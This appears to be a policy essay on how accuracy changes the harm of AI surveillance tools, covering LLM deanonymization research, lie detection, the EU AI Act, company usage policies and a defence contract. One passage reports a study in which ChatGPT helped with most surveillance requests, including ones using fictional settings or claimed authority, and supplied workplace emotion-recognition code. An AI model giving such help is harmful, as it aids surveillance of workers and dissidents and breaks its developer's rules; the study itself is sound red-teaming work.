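An assessor who looked only at the older method would have concluded that hardly anybody could use it to identify anonymous people with confidence. Ordinary commercial models raised the share of people identified at 99% precision about 450-fold. The older method adapts a well-known attack from 2008, so the increase shouldn't be read as one year's progress. But anyone with access to the newer models could have achieved this increase as soon as they thought of combining them. Changing the reasoning setting from low to high raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%.

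The technique is also cheap. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent web access and an edited description of each of 338 Hacker News users. The agent correctly named 226 of them and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who once linked a forum account to a LinkedIn profile was not trying hard to hide, and may have written more revealing posts than a dissident would. The researchers accept this and argue that their false positive rates should carry over to real accounts better than their recall.

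The paper's test on Reddit accounts is far too small to support one of its claims about precision. The paper estimates that a version of the method would keep 90% precision and at least 9% recall even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find. To do so, the method could wrongly name only about one in a million accounts that have no match. The test included only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the method had wrongly named none of them, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and precision would then be under 2%.

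Suppose a government wants to identify 10,000 anonymous critics who all have LinkedIn profiles, and that the Hacker News results apply to them. If it requires 99% precision, the older method exposes about 10 critics. The best new method exposes about 4,510, along with roughly 46 people it names by mistake. Nearly all the harm comes from correct results, and greater accuracy has made the tool far more dangerous.

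A government that doesn't mind arresting the wrong people would not need 99% precision. The older method's top guess was right 5.1% of the time, so a government that used it to look for 10,000 critics and arrested every top match would have caught about 510 of them and up to 9,490 other people. The new method would let it arrest mostly real critics, which would spare thousands of bystanders but be disastrous for the critics. Lermen and colleagues list dissidents, journalists and activists among the people governments could expose this way. Accurate tools may also tempt governments that would not have bothered with mass arrests to target critics, much as better information makes repression more attractive in the model of Stalin's terror.

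The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has said since the 1970s that it would oppose even a reliable polygraph, according to Stanley (2012) in *High-Tech “Mind Readers” Are Latest Effort to Detect Lies*. Stanley wrote that the polygraph is unreliable and harms innocent people, but the ACLU also believes that looking into people's minds without their consent violates human dignity and the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and forced self-incrimination.

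The ACLU's argument that lie detectors are unreliable gets weaker as the technology improves, and campaigners who rely on it alone may have no argument left against an accurate one. Its argument about dignity would still apply, but a ban on those grounds could harm some of the people it is meant to protect. Stanley mentions a murder defendant in Maryland who tried to use a brain scan to show that he was telling the truth, but the judge refused to admit it. If such scans were reliable, a total ban could keep an innocent person in prison. Allowing only voluntary tests would let that person use the scan, but a jury could easily take another defendant's refusal as a sign of guilt.

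### Banning a use or demanding accuracy

A law can forbid a use regardless of how well the tool works, or allow it only if the tool is accurate enough. The US Congress took the first approach in 1988, when it barred most private employers from using lie detectors. The AI Act takes both approaches, in different articles.

Most of the bans in Article 5 of the Act have applied since February 2, 2025. The article forbids software that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, gives the example of police predicting riots or terrorism from facial features alone. Improving the software does not exempt it from either ban.

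These bans have wide gaps. AlgorithmWatch points out that police may still use predictive systems based on "objective and verifiable facts" linked to a crime. The emotion recognition ban would stop a police force from using the interrogation camera to read its own staff's emotions, but not a suspect's. Recital 44 justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. A suspect in a cell has less power than almost any employee, so the same reasoning supports a wider ban. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) criticises the Act for prohibiting emotion recognition only in narrow cases, despite the doubts it raises about the science.

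The interrogation camera would instead count as high-risk, because the Act lists both emotion recognition and police use of "polygraphs or similar tools". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", which their makers must state in the instructions. Other articles require makers to design for human oversight and to help users avoid trusting the output too much. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses.

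Requiring accuracy is more useful here than it may seem. A company could hardly argue that near-chance accuracy is appropriate for an interrogation, and a defence lawyer could quote any honest figure it published. Unlike a ban, the rule also leaves room for tools that turn out to work. But the Act sets no minimum figure, and the instructions go to the police, not the suspect. The rule would not protect the dissident either, because a tool that reliably detected her lies would easily meet it.

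The July amendment also added two bans that apply from December 2, 2026, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A fake nude picture harms the person in it even though it is false, so requiring accuracy would make no sense. Reliability still matters when a developer doesn't intend a system to make such material. The developer then breaks the law only if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and "reproducible" result, so a picture that appears once by fluke would not count.

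AI companies mostly limit surveillance by banning uses. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies follow the EU's wording closely, forbidding customers to infer people's emotions at work or school or to predict crime solely from personal traits. The Anthropic policy that took effect in September 2025 is broader on emotions and forbids tracking anyone's emotional state without consent. Neither company makes an exception for accurate systems. The policies don't bind a firm that builds its own emotion-recognition system, which doesn't require a large language model.

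Governments can negotiate their own terms. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract's wording is more permissive. It allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out automated high-stakes decisions only where existing law or policy requires human approval.

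The contract treats weapons and surveillance differently. For autonomous weapons, it cites a directive that requires rigorous testing, and therefore accuracy. For surveillance, it originally ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a backlash, the two sides agreed on stricter language, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that they had not formally signed it. The new language bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, and it covers personal data the government buys from companies. According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

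The word "intentionally" is a weak point if the system makes mistakes. If it wrongly labels an American as a foreigner and analysts then monitor her, the department could say it never meant to watch an American. The added language does not protect foreigners abroad, however accurate the system is.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards go beyond wording. It runs the models on its own cloud systems with its own filters, and employees with security clearances can watch for violations. This gives someone outside the government a chance to notice misuse, which is more than most watchlists offer. But the work is classified, so the people under surveillance can't see or contest anything. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the new language dealt with questions the original had left open, but that people's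 safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

A written policy also limits misuse only as far as the company enforces it. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 73 of them (66%). It helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used tricks such as fictional settings or claims of official authority.

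ChatGPT was least helpful with disinformation and censorship, where it answered 44% of requests, and most helpful with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, where it answered 11 of 12. One request plainly asked for a system to read job applicants' emotions through a webcam. ChatGPT supplied a design and code, although OpenAI's policy and the EU's workplace ban both appear to forbid that use. When asked about suppressing protests, it declined to help identify dissidents but then described how a government could combine cameras, phone records and social media to find the organisers.

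The 66% figure doesn't measure how ChatGPT responds to surveillance requests in general, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT, and one person scored the answers. Hussain also concedes that much of the information is available in manuals and forums, and did not compare the answers with what a web search would provide. ChatGPT may help mainly by gathering scattered instructions and adapting them to one buyer's needs, which would help a poorly staffed police force more than an experienced surveillance company.

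Hussain did not measure how accurate the resulting systems would be. That would be the most important missing fact about a weapon, but it matters much less for the webcam system, because an employer can reject an applicant over a worthless score as easily as over an accurate one.

### Whether every weak tool now looks dangerous

If errors can harm people, an assessor might start to treat all bad software as a threat. Developers would then waste effort on harmless products and might withhold useful ones, and warnings about dangerous tools would get lost among warnings about harmless ones.

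But an assessor can use the five questions to rule out most weak tools quickly. Suppose a music app chooses songs with the same faulty emotion software as the interrogation camera. When the software guesses wrong, a cheerful listener hears a sad song, notices the mistake and skips the song. Nobody has power over the listener, so the assessor can stop after the second question. The forecasts that Plainfield police ignored would also pass, but the assessor would need to reassess the risk if commanders began ordering patrols into the boxes.

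Harm estimates for weak weapons-making tools also keep most of the reduction for low accuracy, since the method gives no reason to think that a failed recipe will hurt anyone but its user. The method can even lower an estimate. For example, a bank's fairly accurate fraud detector may look worrying, but much less so if the bank responds to a flag only by texting the customer to ask whether a payment is genuine.

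The threshold rule also applies to the assessment itself. Suppose answering the five questions takes $1,000 of staff time, and restricting a dangerous tool would prevent $1 million of harm. The assessment is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tool is dangerous and that the answers would reveal it. Refusing to sell the tool might cost $500,000 whether or not it is dangerous, so refusing is worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is more than 1 in 2. Suspecting that a weak tool is dangerous is therefore often enough reason to ask who will use it, but seldom enough to ban it.

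The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because it can't question millions of customers. It can still ask which deployers have the power to detain, dismiss or deport people, and attach conditions to those sales. A company selling the interrogation camera could require the police to record every score and disclose it to the defence. If a police force refused, the company would know the answer to the fourth question.
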